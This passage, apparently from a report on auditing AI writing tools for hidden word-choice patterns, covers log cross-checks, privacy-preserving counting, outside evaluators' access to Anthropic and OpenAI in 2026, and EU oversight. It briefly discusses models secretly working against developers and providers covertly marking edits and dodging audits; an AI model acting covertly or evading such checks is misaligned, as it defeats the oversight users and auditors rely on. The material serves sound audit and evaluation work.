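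The customer and the provider can check each other's records. A customer that keeps its 800 weekly pairs and later compares them with the provider's logs is very likely to notice missing entries. If 1% of edits were missing at random, the chance of finding all 800 pairs in the logs would be only about 0.03%. A provider that knew which pairs the customer had kept could leave out others without being caught by this check, so the customer should keep its selection private.

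Outside researchers are especially useful when a pattern affects every customer of one tool equally, because they can give the same drafts to many tools. They can also pool evidence from small customers who couldn't run an audit alone.

### Privacy

Monitoring edits means keeping people's drafts, which often contain things they decided not to say. A sentence deleted from a resignation letter may reveal more than anything in the final version. An audit that copies every draft to a central archive could do more harm than the pattern it is meant to detect.

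The organisation can avoid much of this by using invented documents wherever possible. For real documents, a program can count the options on the user's own computer and send the auditor only weekly totals. These totals are enough for the test of individual users, but the auditor needs the user's permission to see any drafts after an alarm. A total from one person can still reveal something, so the auditor should see names only when the investigation requires them.

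AI companies have published methods for studying usage without reading individual conversations. In Clio, which Anthropic described in 2024, a model summarises each conversation without identifying details, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see descriptions of the groups that are large enough. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT conversations used automated classifiers to label messages, so the researchers didn't have to read them.

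These methods were designed to show what people use AI for. They would be little help in finding a hidden pattern, because a summary such as "the user asked for help with a cover letter" leaves out the choice between "although" and "though". Clio could help an auditor learn which topics users write about and decide where to test for slant, but to find the pattern itself, the auditor would need to count the tool's choices.

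Randomised response can protect those counts. Before reporting a choice, the user's device secretly tosses a coin. On heads it reports the true option, and on tails it tosses again and reports A or B at random. Each report is correct 75% of the time, so nobody can be sure what the tool chose in any particular place. If the tool picks A 52% of the time, A will make up 51% of the reports. The auditor can still detect the preference, but needs about 34,500 reports instead of 8,600. The protection gets weaker as one person sends more reports, because a consistent preference becomes detectable despite the noise. The device could send one randomly chosen result per document, though the auditor would then need many more documents.

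When the editing happens entirely on the user's device, the provider may have no text to monitor. The hidden pattern can still leave the device when the author publishes or emails the edited document. But an auditor with a copy of the program can run prepared documents through it as often as they like, without the provider knowing which ones. They may also be able to take it apart, as happened with Claude Code. They need to record the program's version for each test, since an automatic update could change it.

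### Access to providers in late 2026

Companies have recently started letting outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic argued that it can't publish all the information relevant to its safety work because some would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see that information and publish their conclusions.

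EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees have company equipment, a workspace and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides whether something belongs in one of those categories.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), published three weeks later, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so and to describe which important evidence was missing. A report on hidden patterns could face the same problem, since the strongest evidence might be a watermark key or the code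 that picks each token. A company would have good reasons not to publish either, so readers would have to rely on the evaluator's judgement.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The first assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company as saying that assessors will get some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models. The first assessments cover models' alignment and safeguards during training and internal use.

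Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce can use at least one internal model but can't publish results about it. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

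That matters because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticising the narrow scopes and lack of access to internal chat. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

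The criticism is relevant to an audit of writing tools because, if a provider had added a pattern on purpose, staff messages and informal conversations would be among the best places to learn about it. Under Apollo's terms, employees who are not on an approved list can't discuss anything substantive with assessors unless OpenAI is told. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

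None of the announced assessments includes a stated plan to look for hidden patterns in edits. The closest are Apollo's work on covert behaviour and Transluce's review of tests for deception and manipulation. Apollo looks for models that act against their developers, whereas a provider's own covert mark would be something the developers wanted. METR could probably use its broad access at Anthropic to investigate such a mark, if it had a reason to. An evaluator would also have to examine the software around the model, because that software can put a customer number into an edit. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face has warned, in the case of AI agents, that testing a model alone can miss the effects of the software around it.

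Regulators can instead request information from providers. The EU's AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models, gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has also shown interest in inside access, asking experts in the European Commission's *Call for participants* for advice on embedded evaluations of the models that pose the greatest risks.

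Providers of those models can follow a voluntary code of practice, separate from the one on watermarks. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* says signatories will keep monitoring a model after putting it on the market. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, the AI Office told signatories at a meeting on 17 July that this monitoring can include analysing how people use a model. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* adds that information about how models behave in real-world use can complement pre-release tests.

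A provider could reasonably test edits as part of that kind of monitoring, but neither account of the meeting mentions such tests. The chapter also focuses on severe, large-scale risks from the most advanced models, and its drafters expected its obligations to apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. It applies to providers of models rather than of finished AI systems, although signatories should consider the software that might foreseeably use their model. The code would therefore not normally require a company that builds a grammar checker with another firm's model to monitor the checker's edits, and the model's provider might consider a small preference in word choice too minor to report.
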